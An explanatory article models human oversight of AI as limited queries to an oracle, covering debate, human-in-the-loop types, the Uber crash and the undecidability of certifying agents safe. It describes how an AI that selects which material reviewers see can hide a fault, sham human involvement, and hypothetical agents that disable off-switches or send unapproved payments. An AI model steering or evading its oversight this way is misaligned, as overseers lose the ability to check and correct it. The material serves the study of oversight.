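# Modelling human oversight of AI as limited questions to an overseer

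## An overseer as someone who answers questions

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person decides what the system may do, or which of its outputs count as good. The person might be a rater who scores answers during training, an engineer who approves code before release or a lawyer who signs off a draft. AI systems produce far more work than these people have time to read. Researchers call the search for oversight methods that still work under this limit "scalable oversight".

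One strand of that research borrows its model from theoretical computer science. It treats the overseer, the person or group whose judgement the arrangement relies on, as a source of answers, and everything else (the software, the AI systems and the written rules) as a computation that can make a limited number of queries to that source. A query is a single question with an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Describing an arrangement this way makes it possible to work out which tasks it can do at all, how many queries it needs, and what a particular set of answers proves.

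### Oracle machines

In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers that a computation can consult without seeing how they are produced. A computation that can consult one is called an oracle machine. It works like a clerk following a rulebook that fixes every move. At certain points the clerk has to write down a yes-or-no question, phone someone to ask it, and continue under whichever rule fits the answer. The person on the phone is the oracle. The clerk doesn't find out how that person reached the answer, and couldn't have worked it out from the rulebook.

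The formal version used here follows *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper. M is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer running a program, and its input x is a string of n bits. The oracle is a function O: {0,1}^l → {0,1}, which assigns a one-bit answer to every l-bit question. M can write a query z on its tape and receives the answer O(z) one step later. M^O denotes M with access to O, and M^O(x) is its output on input x. If a strict lawyer replaces a lenient one as the oracle, M^O may give a different output on the same input even though M is unchanged.

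Each answer adds one step to M's running time, even if the overseer is a lawyer who needs an afternoon to give it. Running time therefore doesn't measure human effort, and anyone who cares about that effort has to count the queries separately.

For oversight, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors interpret M as a set of natural-language rules and instructions that a language model follows. O is human judgement, along with any other external feedback, such as search results, camera or sensor readings, and replies from another program. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses a narrower interpretation in which each query is a question to human judgement only. The difference matters when counting queries, because under the wider interpretation a thermometer reading and a lawyer's opinion each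 count as one query.

An oracle may also answer with some randomness, in which case O(z) is a random variable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) specifies that every query gets a fresh draw from it, even when the question is a repeat. This suits a large pool of raters in which each query reaches a new person, but it suits a single overseer poorly, since someone who misreads a clause once will probably misread it the same way again.

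### Where the model comes from

Alan Turing introduced the oracle in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He supposed that there was some means of solving a certain class of problems about whole numbers, and said only that it "cannot be a machine". His o-machines were ordinary machines with one special internal state. When the machine enters that state, it refers a formula to the oracle and then moves to one of two further states, depending on the answer. Turing's oracle is never wrong, unlike any human overseer. It also answers questions that no program could, but the analogy with an overseer doesn't require human judgement to be uncomputable, only that the computation at hand contains no program for it.

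Dana Angluin brought the idea into machine learning. In 1987 she described a learner that questions a "minimally adequate teacher". *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares six kinds of query. Two of them are membership queries, which ask whether an item falls under the concept, and equivalence queries, which ask whether a description of the concept is right and, if not, where it fails. Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly.

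Paul Christiano, who has proposed several schemes for training AI systems under human supervision, considered an agent that can query its overseer while it acts. In his view, this access makes the agent's problem easier, but the agent still has to act sensibly when the overseer isn't available. While at OpenAI, he also co-wrote *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. In its mathematics, the paper replaced the judge with a fast algorithm H that returns one bit. The 2023 model allows the human part to be a black box, so nobody has to be able to write the judge's standard as a program.

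### A contract with 1,024 clauses

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors motivate their work with the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Whether the text is correct depends on human judgement, ultimately a court's, and mistakes as small as a misplaced comma have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Paying experts to read an entire contract to produce one training label is impractical.

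The running example from here on is a simplified contract with 1,024 clauses, drafted by an AI system. The overseer can look at one clause at a time and say whether it is acceptable, and the contract is acceptable if every clause is. In the notation above, x is the text of the contract, z is a single clause, and O(z) is 1 if the overseer accepts it. The simplest M goes through the clauses in order, outputs 0 at the first refusal, and outputs 1 if it gets to the end. An acceptable contract therefore takes 1,024 queries, or about 85 hours of a lawyer's time at five minutes a clause (an invented figure). The aim is to find an M that makes far fewer queries.

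Changing the order in which the clauses are checked doesn't reduce the number of questions needed in the worst case. After the overseer has accepted 1,023 clauses, the last may still be bad, and none of the earlier answers bears on it. Angluin used an argument of this kind for a learner who must find one hidden item among 2^n and can ask about only one item at a time. In the worst case the learner needs 2^n − 1 queries, which is 1,023 for n = 10. The contract needs one more because it may have no bad clause at all. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either, since fifty clauses drawn at random will include a lone bad clause about one time in twenty. Substantially reducing the number of questions requires either adding something to the set-up, such as a party that knows where the fault is and has a reason to point it out, or settling for a weaker conclusion than "every clause is acceptable".

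The example also leaves out contradictions between clauses. Clauses 12 and 700 may each be fine alone but contradict each other. Checking every pair would take the overseer 523,776 more queries.

### Five terms

Queries are adaptive if they may depend on the answers to earlier ones. For example, if the overseer refuses clause 40 and M therefore asks about the definition in clause 3 that clause 40 relies on, the second query is adaptive. If M instead fixes a list of fifty clauses to ask about before it receives any answers, the queries are non-adaptive. A plan for ten adaptive yes-or-no queries can contain up to 1,023 different questions, compared with ten for a non-adaptive plan, because each answer can lead to a different next question. Any single run still asks only ten of them.

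A question is decidable if some procedure always stops and answers it correctly in every case. Whether the contract has an unacceptable clause is decidable with the overseer's help, because a procedure can ask about each clause in turn. The classic undecidable question is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. When the oracle's answers are random, the definition needs a margin for error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the usual margin, which requires M^O to output 1 with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. Running the procedure several times and taking the majority answer widens the gap between these probabilities.

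Tractable means that the time or the number of queries grows polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the size of the case. One query per clause or per pair of clauses is tractable, but one per possible selection of clauses is not, because there are 2^1024 selections. Under this broad definition, even reading the entire contract is tractable, although the example assumes that nobody wants to pay for a full reading.

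PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A program can work through an enormous number of games one after another while keeping only the current line of play in memory. Researchers in this field use the class to describe how far strong but untrusted helpers can extend the range of problems a weak judge can decide.

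A relativising result holds whatever oracle the computation consults. Turing gave an early example. He had already proved that no ordinary machine can determine, for every ordinary machine, whether it will keep printing figures forever. In his 1939 paper, he remarks that the same argument directly shows that no o-machine can determine this for every o-machine.

Two of the best-known theorems about checking other people's computations do not relativise, which means, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, that they fail once computations may consult a black box. Both concern a verifier, the weak party that checks a claim, and a prover, the powerful and untrusted party that argues for it. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a fast verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single prover of unlimited power. By the PCP theorem, a prover can rewrite the solution to any problem whose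 solutions are quick to check so that a verifier who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing an error. These theorems apply to tasks with a precise mathematical definition, where the verifier has the code that separates right answers from wrong ones. Nobody has such code for "this clause is acceptable". It is therefore worth checking early whether a theorem about verifying AI work relativises, though one that doesn't may still be useful for software and mathematics.

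### What a description of an arrangement must contain

Many arrangements are called human review, and they establish quite different things. To tell them apart, we have to specify four things.

1. What the overseer can answer. Suppose the overseer could answer "is there a bad clause anywhere in this stretch?" One query about the whole contract would settle whether it is acceptable, and ten more, each halving the stretch, would find a lone bad clause. No human can answer that without reading the stretch, so the example rules it out. Sometimes the narrow question is the awkward one. Angluin mentions X-rays of possible tumours, where a program may struggle to produce a realistic single case to show the expert, and where a question in more general terms might get a more reliable answer.

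2. How many queries the overseer will take, and whether later ones may depend on earlier answers.

3. Who chooses the questions. A fixed rule could do it, or a random draw, or an AI system. If the system that drafted the contract picks the clauses, 1,023 acceptances prove nothing about the one it held back. Fifty acceptances from a random draw are at least evidence that bad clauses are rare: if one clause in twenty were bad, such a sample would miss all of them less than one time in ten. Where an AI system selects the material, the excerpt also has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues make this a condition of debate when agents reveal small parts of a text too large to show whole.

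4. How reliable the answers are, and whether the mistakes are independent of one another. An overseer who misjudges one clause in a hundred will get about ten wrong in a full reading, so even 1,024 queries do not buy certainty.

### Two ways of counting

Published results measure the burden on the judging side by the number of queries to the overseer or by the number of bits the judge reads from a transcript, the written record of a computation. In the formal model, the transcript has one bit for every step of M. For a language model, it is the text the model produces.

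The three bits of the PCP theorem belong to the second kind, and no human answers questions there. The pixel counts in the 2018 debate paper's small experiment also belong to it, since they count what a judge sees. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, while two agents competed over what it should conclude. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six.

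Brown-Cohen and colleagues count queries, and their main claim is that a fixed number of human judgements can suffice however long the computation is. In one of their theorems, though, the verifier's running time still grows with the memory that the computation uses, so the number of queries can stay constant while the amount of reading grows. In the contract example, a single query about a 600-character clause requires reading 4,800 bits, at eight bits a character.

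It also matters whose queries a paper counts. In the 2023 model, both the verifier and the two debating AI systems may consult O. During training, the debaters' queries take no human time, because the systems predict what a human would answer from what they have already learned. Only the verifier's queries go to real raters, and those stop once training ends. The debate still runs when the system is in use, and the user trusts the first system's output unless its opponent points out a flaw.

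## Writing down who is asked what, and when

A person can take part in every run of an AI system without influencing its output. Their influence depends on how the software uses their answers, which a label such as "human review" doesn't reveal. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) used oracle machines to distinguish systems by how they use these answers in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted in 2026.

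Their basic notion is the real query, which is a question to the person that can change, depending on the answer, which outputs the machine may still produce. For a route planner, "Do you want to avoid motorways?" is a real query if a yes rules out some routes, but not if the planner shows the same route either way.

### Three types

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three types of arrangement and illustrate each with a route planner in a car.

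In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real query to the person. It computes a total function, so it produces an output for every input without anyone's help, and the person can only stop it or disregard the result. With a route planner, for example, the driver enters an origin and a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

In an endpoint action, the machine does all its work first and then asks one real query, whose answer settles the output. Here the planner shows several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. The formal counterpart is a many-one reduction. This is a computable rule f that turns each case x of a problem A into a single question f(x) for an oracle that decides problem B, in such a way that

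x ∈ A if and only if f(x) ∈ B.

The machine has to pass on the oracle's answer unchanged, so it can't even reverse it. This restriction matters in the theory, because no many-one reduction turns "does this program run forever?" into "does this program stop?", although a machine that may reverse the answer needs only one query. Chiodo and colleagues leave open when the distinction matters for human oracles. Often it won't, because one can ask a lawyer whether a clause is acceptable instead of whether it is faulty.

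In an involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real query and computes in between, and the number of queries need not be limited in advance. The formal counterpart is a Turing reduction, a procedure that decides A in finitely many steps and can consult the oracle for B as often as it needs. For example, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when, does some computing, asks when the driver has to be there, then asks what they need to bring and whether anyone else is coming. It may then give a route, or advise the driver to take the train, go on a day closer to the sibling's birthday, or stay at home because of the weather.

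The lawyer can oversee the 1,024-clause contract in any of these three ways. In trivial monitoring, the system files its draft unless the lawyer stops it. In an endpoint action, the lawyer could choose among three finished drafts. In an involved interaction, the system could ask about clause 40 and then, depending on the answer, about the definition that clause 40 relies on.

The distinction between trivial monitoring and endpoint action depends on what counts as the output, so it is less firm than the definitions suggest. Suppose a driver can only accept or reject the planner's route. If the output is the route on the screen, the driver has no influence on it, but if the output is the trip that happens, the same yes or no is a real query. The same difficulty arises when a lawyer signs off a single draft, so a description has to state where the machine's output ends before it names a type.

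Arrangements that involve a person only now and then don't fit the three types well either. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems in which people and machines decide together. Its three classes are accept-or-reject review, systems in which an extra machine step assigns each case to the person or the machine, and repeated exchange between the two. Chiodo and colleagues require a real query in every run. A content filter that refers one message in a hundred to a moderator meets that requirement for that message but handles the other 99 without a person. For such a filter, it is more informative to give the type for each kind of case and how often each kind comes up.

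### Between one question and no limit

Chiodo and colleagues chose to examine only the extremes, a single query and an unlimited number, and left out the many intermediate kinds of reduction in computability theory. Most working arrangements probably fall between these extremes, though, since a lawyer's time is always limited. Examples include a budget of fifty clauses, or a single round in which the machine hands over to the lawyer, takes back the answer and finishes the job.

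So does a list of non-adaptive queries. A reduction that uses such a list is called a truth-table reduction, because a table specifies the output for each combination of answers. It is a bounded truth-table reduction if the same limit on the list's length holds for all inputs.

A route planner works from such a list if it always asks whether the driver prefers speed or efficiency and how far apart fuel stations may be. It is an involved interaction if we count the queries it actually makes. But Chiodo and colleagues place it only slightly above an endpoint action in computational power, because the machine could save its questions and ask them at the end as one big question. This works only if the person accepts compound questions. If each query is one yes-or-no question about one clause, a list of fifty still takes fifty queries.

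A fixed list can always replace a bounded number of adaptive queries, but it may have to be much longer. Suppose the machine asks at most k yes-or-no questions. Its first question is the same in every run on a given input. The second may depend on the first answer, so there are at most two candidates for it. There are at most four for the third, and 2^(k−1) for the last. In total, that makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1.

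One can draw up the list by running the machine on every possible sequence of made-up answers and writing down each question that comes up. *Oracle complexity classes and local measurements on physical Hamiltonians* (2019) also uses this method. The overseer then answers the whole list, and the machine uses only the answers along the path it would have followed. Two adaptive queries become three fixed ones: the opening question, the follow-up to a yes and the follow-up to a no. Ten become 1,023. *Hierarchical Unambiguity* proves that, for some oracles, 2^k − 2 fixed queries can't replace k adaptive ones, so no general method can use a shorter list.

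If each answer takes five minutes, ten adaptive queries take fifty minutes of a lawyer's time and the fixed list takes about 85 hours. But the fixed list can be split among 1,023 lawyers, one question each, and finished in five minutes, which might be worth the money if the system is waiting for the answers.

The exchange doesn't work in reverse for the contract, because the worst case requires 1,024 queries however we choose the next clause. It does work for some other oracles. Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues studied when adaptive questions reduce the number of queries needed, and one of their examples is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose we want to know which of 1,023 programs will stop. We can first ask whether at least 512 of them will. To put this to the oracle, we write one program that runs all 1,023 side by side and stops as soon as 512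 of them have, and ask whether it stops. Nine more questions of this kind give the exact total. We then run all the programs until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. Neither step works for the contract, because the overseer can't answer questions about totals and waiting doesn't reveal which clauses are bad.

An involved interaction has no such limit k, but a list of questions can still replace it unless some sequence of answers would keep the machine asking forever. If the machine is certain to stop whatever the overseer answers, then for any given input there is a longest possible run, and the list is finite. This is true of any arrangement with a deadline. In practice, then, the advantage of adaptive questioning is that it needs fewer questions, since a long enough list would reach the same results.

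That saving can decide whether a person can do the job at all. Chiodo and colleagues compare two ways to pick one option out of 2^20 (1,048,576): answering twenty yes-or-no questions, or making a single choice from a menu of all the options. The menu is computationally simpler, since it needs only an endpoint action. But a person can answer twenty questions in a few minutes, whereas reading the menu at one option a second would take twelve days without a break. A count of queries therefore means little unless the description also states how large each query is.

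### People who change their minds

The formalism represents the person by a function f, which assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. People's answers actually vary. Chiodo and colleagues themselves cite a study of about 35,000 scan readings in which radiologists judged prostate images more pessimistically later in the day.

They reply that f is fixed only from the developer's point of view. The developer can't choose the answers and has to design the machine to cope with whatever they are. If the same question gets a different answer later in the day, the time of asking can count as part of the question. They also compare the person with the coin flips in a randomised program. Each run uses one sequence of flips, but the program is good because it works for most sequences. So they treat the whole arrangement as an oracle machine, without assuming that the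 human is consistent, truthful or even the same person throughout.

This is enough for classifying arrangements, because the type depends on how the machine uses the answers. It gives less support to arguments that rely on asking twice or in a different order. Once the time is part of the question, the lawyer's yes to clause 40 on Monday is formally unrelated to what they would answer on Tuesday. Replacing ten adaptive queries with 1,023 fixed ones may also fail, because it assumes that a question gets the same answer in the middle of a long list as it would straight after the question that led to it. The replacement still works with the independent random answers that Holland and colleagues assume, as long as the list keeps repeated questions as separate entries, but a reviewer who is tired by question 900 doesn't satisfy that assumption.

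### Involvement that exists only on paper

It is easy to show that a person is present, but much harder to show how much the machine will consult them. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a program's structure may show that it can consult someone, but the classification requires proof that it never finishes without doing so. They also describe several ways human involvement can be a sham.

The machine may ask the person for a genuine judgement and then ignore the answer. Such a question isn't a real query by the definition above, because the answer can't change the output. The machine may also do the opposite of what the person decided. The answer then does affect the output, so counting real queries won't reveal the problem.

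The machine might also ask something it could have worked out itself. The paper's example is "What is 1+1?" If the program would continue differently after a wrong answer, this counts as a real query, even though answering it requires no human judgement.

It is also possible to make the opposite error and dismiss a question that matters. Suppose a machine must guess a whole number n, given only that n = m + k, where m and k are whole numbers it has no information about. It asks whether m is even. The answer alone rules out no value of n, because k could be anything. It then asks whether k is even, and the two answers together determine whether n is even. By the definition, only the second question is real, but it would have been idle too if the machine had skipped the first. An auditor who tests each question alone would therefore dismiss both as idle.

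The definition suggests a check that takes none of the overseer's time. The auditor reruns the machine with different answers and compares the outputs. Changing one answer at a time isn't enough. For example, if a draft is stopped only when two reviewers both object, changing one of two approvals to an objection doesn't change the outcome. The auditor has to try combinations of answers. Twenty yes-or-no queries have 1,048,576 combinations, which is feasible for fast software but not for a system that takes an hour per run. Reruns also don't expose the "1+1" kind of question. To identify those, someone has to consider whether the developers could have written the answer into the program.

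### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian, the first recorded death of this kind. An Uber employee sat at the wheel and could brake or steer, but had no other way to affect the car's decisions. Chiodo and colleagues classify this arrangement as trivial monitoring. Uber expected the employee to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, because touching either would have switched off the self-driving mode.

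The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software had no category for someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk. For the next 4.1 seconds, it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it determined that impact was inevitable, began a controlled slowdown and gave the operator the first warning. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, since about 6 seconds before the collision and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

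A warning 0.2 seconds ahead leaves about the minimum time a person needs to react. The car's classifications had kept changing for several seconds, but it sent the operator no query in that time. The operator could have intervened unprompted, but after 19 minutes with nothing to do, few people would still be watching closely. According to a commentary in the Harvard JOLT Digest, operators disengage when a system is right most of the time, so they are least able to react when it fails, and they then absorb the legal and moral blame. In the Uber case, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, and Chiodo and colleagues object that the law did not hold the company accountable.

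Actually querying the overseer doesn't guarantee a useful answer. When Notre-Dame caught fire in April 2019, the detection system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day, sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than thirty minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues count this as an endpoint action. The system made its one query without giving the employee the information he needed to answer it.

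### What more questions are supposed to achieve

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction wherever possible. One of their reasons is the established mathematical result that, with the same oracle, a machine that may ask repeatedly can solve every problem that a machine with one final question can solve, and some others. They conclude that a designer working with a particular person should ask that person more than once.

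Their other reasons concern safety and are not backed by theorems. A person who answers more real queries has more influence on the result and more chances to bring in their own values. The person may also notice a problem early, for example when a credit-scoring system asks about an applicant's religion. Because the machine has to put each question in terms a person understands, they also argue that asking more questions shrinks the part of the computation that nobody can follow.

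This last argument is the weakest. Understanding the questions doesn't make the computation between them understandable, and the system may choose its questions for reasons that nobody can see. If the system that drafted the contract selects fifty clauses for the lawyer, the lawyer will understand all fifty questions and still not know why the system picked those clauses.

Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Long exchanges tire people, biases can build up over many small decisions, and a large number of interactions may hide how little any of them changed. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, in which putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. Their own list of failures came from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, supplemented by the research literature.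 The list helps a designer see what might go wrong, but it doesn't compare accident rates between the three types, and whether another question makes a given system safer still has to be measured.

They also describe a trade-off, which they call unavoidable, between explaining a result and attributing responsibility for it. In an endpoint action, the person's part is clear because they approved the output, but they may not have known how the machine arrived at it. An involved interaction can leave a log of questions and answers that others can follow, but it is harder to determine which step led to the harm, because each answer changes what the machine asks next and each question changes how the person sees the case.

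"Unavoidable" is too strong for this argument, which uses no formal measure of either explainability or responsibility. Investigators who still have the software can rerun it with one answer changed and see how much that answer mattered. They can't rerun the person, who would have faced different questions and perhaps thought about them differently, so the difficulty remains for the human's part of the exchange. Attribution can also be clear but unfair, as the Uber case showed. When nobody can trace the cause, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts learn from British rulings on asbestos. Workers with mesothelioma couldn't prove which employer's fibres had made them ill, so the courts held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk, sometimes in proportion to the time each had exposed the worker.

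European law distinguishes some of these arrangements. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA because banks relied so heavily on its scores that they were in effect passing on its decision. Chiodo and colleagues interpret this as an endpoint action that had reverted to trivial monitoring, since a bank that accepts everyone above a threshold and refuses everyone below it computes a total function. Based on regulators' guidance, they think one query is enough to fall outside Article 22 if a person really weighs up the output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further and requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems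 while they are in use, but this duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Neither law specifies how many questions the person must be asked or who chooses them. Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to name the three types in their guidance and to recommend involved interaction.

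## Sorting out the questions no answers can settle

Checking the 1,024-clause contract takes a long time, but it ends once the overseer has answered a query about every clause. Suppose the AI system that drafted the contract also writes a program to administer it. The program reads incoming messages, works out what is owed and sends payments, and it is meant to run for years. The lawyer wants to know whether it will ever send a payment that nobody approved. No procedure answers this correctly for every program, and asking the lawyer more questions doesn't help. Finding out first what kind of question one has can therefore avoid wasting people's time.

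### From stopping to misbehaving

The proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose there were a checker D that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program will stop on that input. We could then write a program G that takes the code of some program p and uses D to find out whether p stops when it receives its own code. If D's answer is yes, G runs forever, and if D's answer is no, G stops. When we run G on its own code, D's answer is about G itself, and G does the opposite of what D reports. D is wrong either way, so no such checker exists.

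The result for forbidden actions follows by a reduction from the halting problem. Take any program P and any input w, and write an agent that does two things:

1. It runs P on w internally, without letting any of P's actions reach the outside world.
2. If that run stops, it sends an unapproved payment.

The agent sends the payment if and only if P stops on w. A checker that could decide whether any given program will ever send an unapproved payment would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for any other action a program can take.

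The difficulty remains even when the code is open and easy to read. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does the forbidden thing at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture implies that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The lawyer could understand every line of this program and still not know whether it is safe.

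### Rice's theorem

H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to almost every question about what programs compute. Write φ_x for the function that program x computes, which is undefined on any input where x never stops. Let P be a set containing some but not all of these functions. Then no algorithm decides, for every program x, whether φ_x is in P.

The proof is again a reduction. Suppose that the function that is undefined everywhere is not in P, and choose a program q whose function is. Given a machine M and an input w, build a program that first runs M on w and then behaves exactly like q. If M stops, the new program computes the same function as q, which is in P. If M never stops, the new program never produces anything, so its function is not in P. An algorithm that decided membership of P would therefore solve the halting problem. (If the function that is undefined everywhere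 does belong to P, the argument works with the functions outside P instead.)

The theorem covers only questions about a program's behaviour. Whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines is a question about its text, and anyone can answer it by counting the lines.

Nobody has to be able to write P down, so P can be "every output is one that this lawyer would accept". Letting the procedure query the lawyer does not help. If it did, the same construction would solve the halting problem with the lawyer's help, so the lawyer's answers would have to contain the information about which programs stop. People can work that out for many programs, but not for all of them.

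### A violation can be seen, its absence can't

If the payment program sends an unapproved payment at step 5,000, anyone watching knows it is unsafe, but a million steps without one wouldn't show that it is safe. Computer scientists call a set recognisable if some procedure eventually confirms every member and never confirms anything else, although it may run forever on non-members. The set of unsafe programs is recognisable, because we can run any program and wait for it to do something unsafe. The set of safe programs isn't, because if it were, we could run both procedures side by side on any program until one of them confirmed it as safe or unsafe. That would give us the decision procedure that the reduction rules out.

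Pérez-Acle applies this to a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for programs it may admit and one for programs it must refuse. Every entry needs finite evidence that a machine can check. For a prohibition such as "never send an unapproved payment", the rulebook for refusals can cover every unsafe program, but the rulebook for admissions always leaves out some safe ones.

Two other common requirements are harder still, because neither rulebook can be complete. One is confidentiality, which means that what the program publishes must not depend on a secret. Suppose we run the program with two different secrets, and one run publishes a figure while the other has published nothing. The second run may have stopped, which would be a leak, or it may only be slow. The other requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer. An unanswered request may still be answered later, and a program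 that has answered every request so far may never answer the next one.

Before using any queries, we should check whether the question is about the program's text or its behaviour, whether it sets a limit on steps and inputs, and whether a single event could settle it. For arbitrary programs with no limit on running time, some typical questions sort as follows.

| Question about an arbitrary program | Can a yes be confirmed? | Can a no be confirmed? |
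|---|---|---|
| Does its code contain the payment command? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it send an unapproved payment within 1,000 steps of this message? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it ever send one after this message? | Yes | Not in general |
| Does it eventually answer every possible message? | Not in general | Not in general |
| Does it publish the same figures whatever the secret is? | Not in general | Not in general |

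Rewording a requirement can move it to a better row. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program fulfils by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. A finite record shows that this has happened, and nothing the program does later can undo it. But the reworded requirement is weaker. For example, a record that the program asked for approval before its first payment doesn't show that it will ask before its second.

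### Does a more powerful oracle help?

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a version of the result for corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Most of the paper constructs such an agent from five separate goals in strict order of priority. An attacker might overwrite those goals, however, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary agent after such an attack. For an agent A, an environment E and any behaviour B that violates corrigibility, such as disabling the off-switch, he defines

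EVERBAD = {⟨A, E⟩ : Pr[A in E ever triggers B] > 0}.

No program that always stops can decide EVERBAD (Proposition 4). The proof is the reduction above, with an agent that takes a forbidden action if a given program stops and otherwise does nothing.

Corollary 1 goes further by giving the checker an oracle. It uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems by difficulty. Level 1 contains the recognisable sets, including the halting problem. With an oracle for the halting problem, a machine can recognise the sets at level 2, and each further level needs a stronger oracle. Nayebi assigns each oversight protocol an oracle O_P, the set of its valid transcripts, and argues that for current protocols, including debate, this set is at level 1 or below. He then lets agents and environments consult O_P too. In that setting, even a checker with O_P cannot decide which agents ever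 misbehave, whatever the level of O_P. He concludes that no protocol of finite power can certify safety without a time limit.

This conclusion depends on the agents having the same oracle as the checker. In the proof, the agent simulates a machine that consults O_P and passes each of the machine's queries to O_P. If the agent and its environment are instead ordinary programs, a checker with a halting oracle needs only one query. It writes a program that tries every possible course of events for one step, then for two steps, and so on, and stops at the first violation. Then it asks the oracle whether this program stops. If the answer is no, no violation can ever occur. Pérez-Acle proves that, for ordinary programs, a halting oracle settles prohibitions, and an oracle one level higher also settles confidentiality and whether every request gets an answer.

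The corollary shows that a checker can't settle the question for all agents that share its oracle, but it leaves open whether some oracle could settle it for ordinary agents. How much this matters depends on the oracle. If it is human judgement, the shared access is realistic, since an AI system can often ask its overseer or predict the answer. In that case we don't need the hierarchy, because Turing's 1939 argument holds for any oracle. A halting oracle, by contrast, is hypothetical, and a lawyer who can't settle Goldbach's conjecture isn't one. The practical conclusion still holds for ordinary programs, but for the simpler reason that people can't in general foresee which programs will stop.

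The corollary also puts the misbehaving agents in the wrong class, though this doesn't affect the undecidability result. It places them in Π_{k+1} when O_P is at level k, but the formula in its proof ("at every time t, no violation has occurred") describes the agents that never misbehave. Misbehaving agents satisfy the negation ("there is a time t at which a violation has occurred"), which puts them in Σ_{k+1}. For k = 0, the stated class would make EVERBAD decidable, which contradicts Proposition 4.

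### No method for all agents, or none for this one

Several papers from 2026 draw much broader conclusions from these theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a system can't be both truly general and verifiably safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways nobody can predict.

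The theorems rule out a method that works for all agents, but they still allow a proof about the particular agent someone wants to use. For example, a short inspection can prove that a payment program is safe if it contains no payment command and has no way to create or call one. For a single agent, the question is always decidable in the formal sense, because the right answer is either yes or no, and one of two very short programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no", gives it. We still need a proof of which program is right, and the Goldbach program shows that such a proof can be very hard to find.

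Any particular method of proof leaves out some safe agents. Pérez-Acle constructs one for each rulebook that never clears an unsafe program. The agent searches for evidence that the rulebook clears the agent itself, and misbehaves if it finds any. The rulebook can't clear it without making a mistake, so the search never ends and the agent is safe. The agent's code is longer than the rulebook's by a roughly constant amount. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was between 938 and 949 characters. Anyone who follows this argument can add a rule that admits the agent, but the enlarged rulebook then leaves out another one. Still, for every safe agent there is some rulebook that clears it and never clears an unsafe program.

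A gatekeeper can often tolerate such gaps. It needs a list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, and it can reject any program not on the list. The Linux kernel's verifier for extensions works this way, rejecting any extension it can't prove safe. People already accept this restriction on kernel extensions, although Nayebi thinks they are unlikely to restrict AI agents to a class that can be checked.

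*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) turns this idea into a general reply. It proposes building AI systems from components proved to have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. Above all, the system must be certain to stop. An ordinary neural network meets this condition for a single output, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle we could run the network on each and check every output with a judge function.

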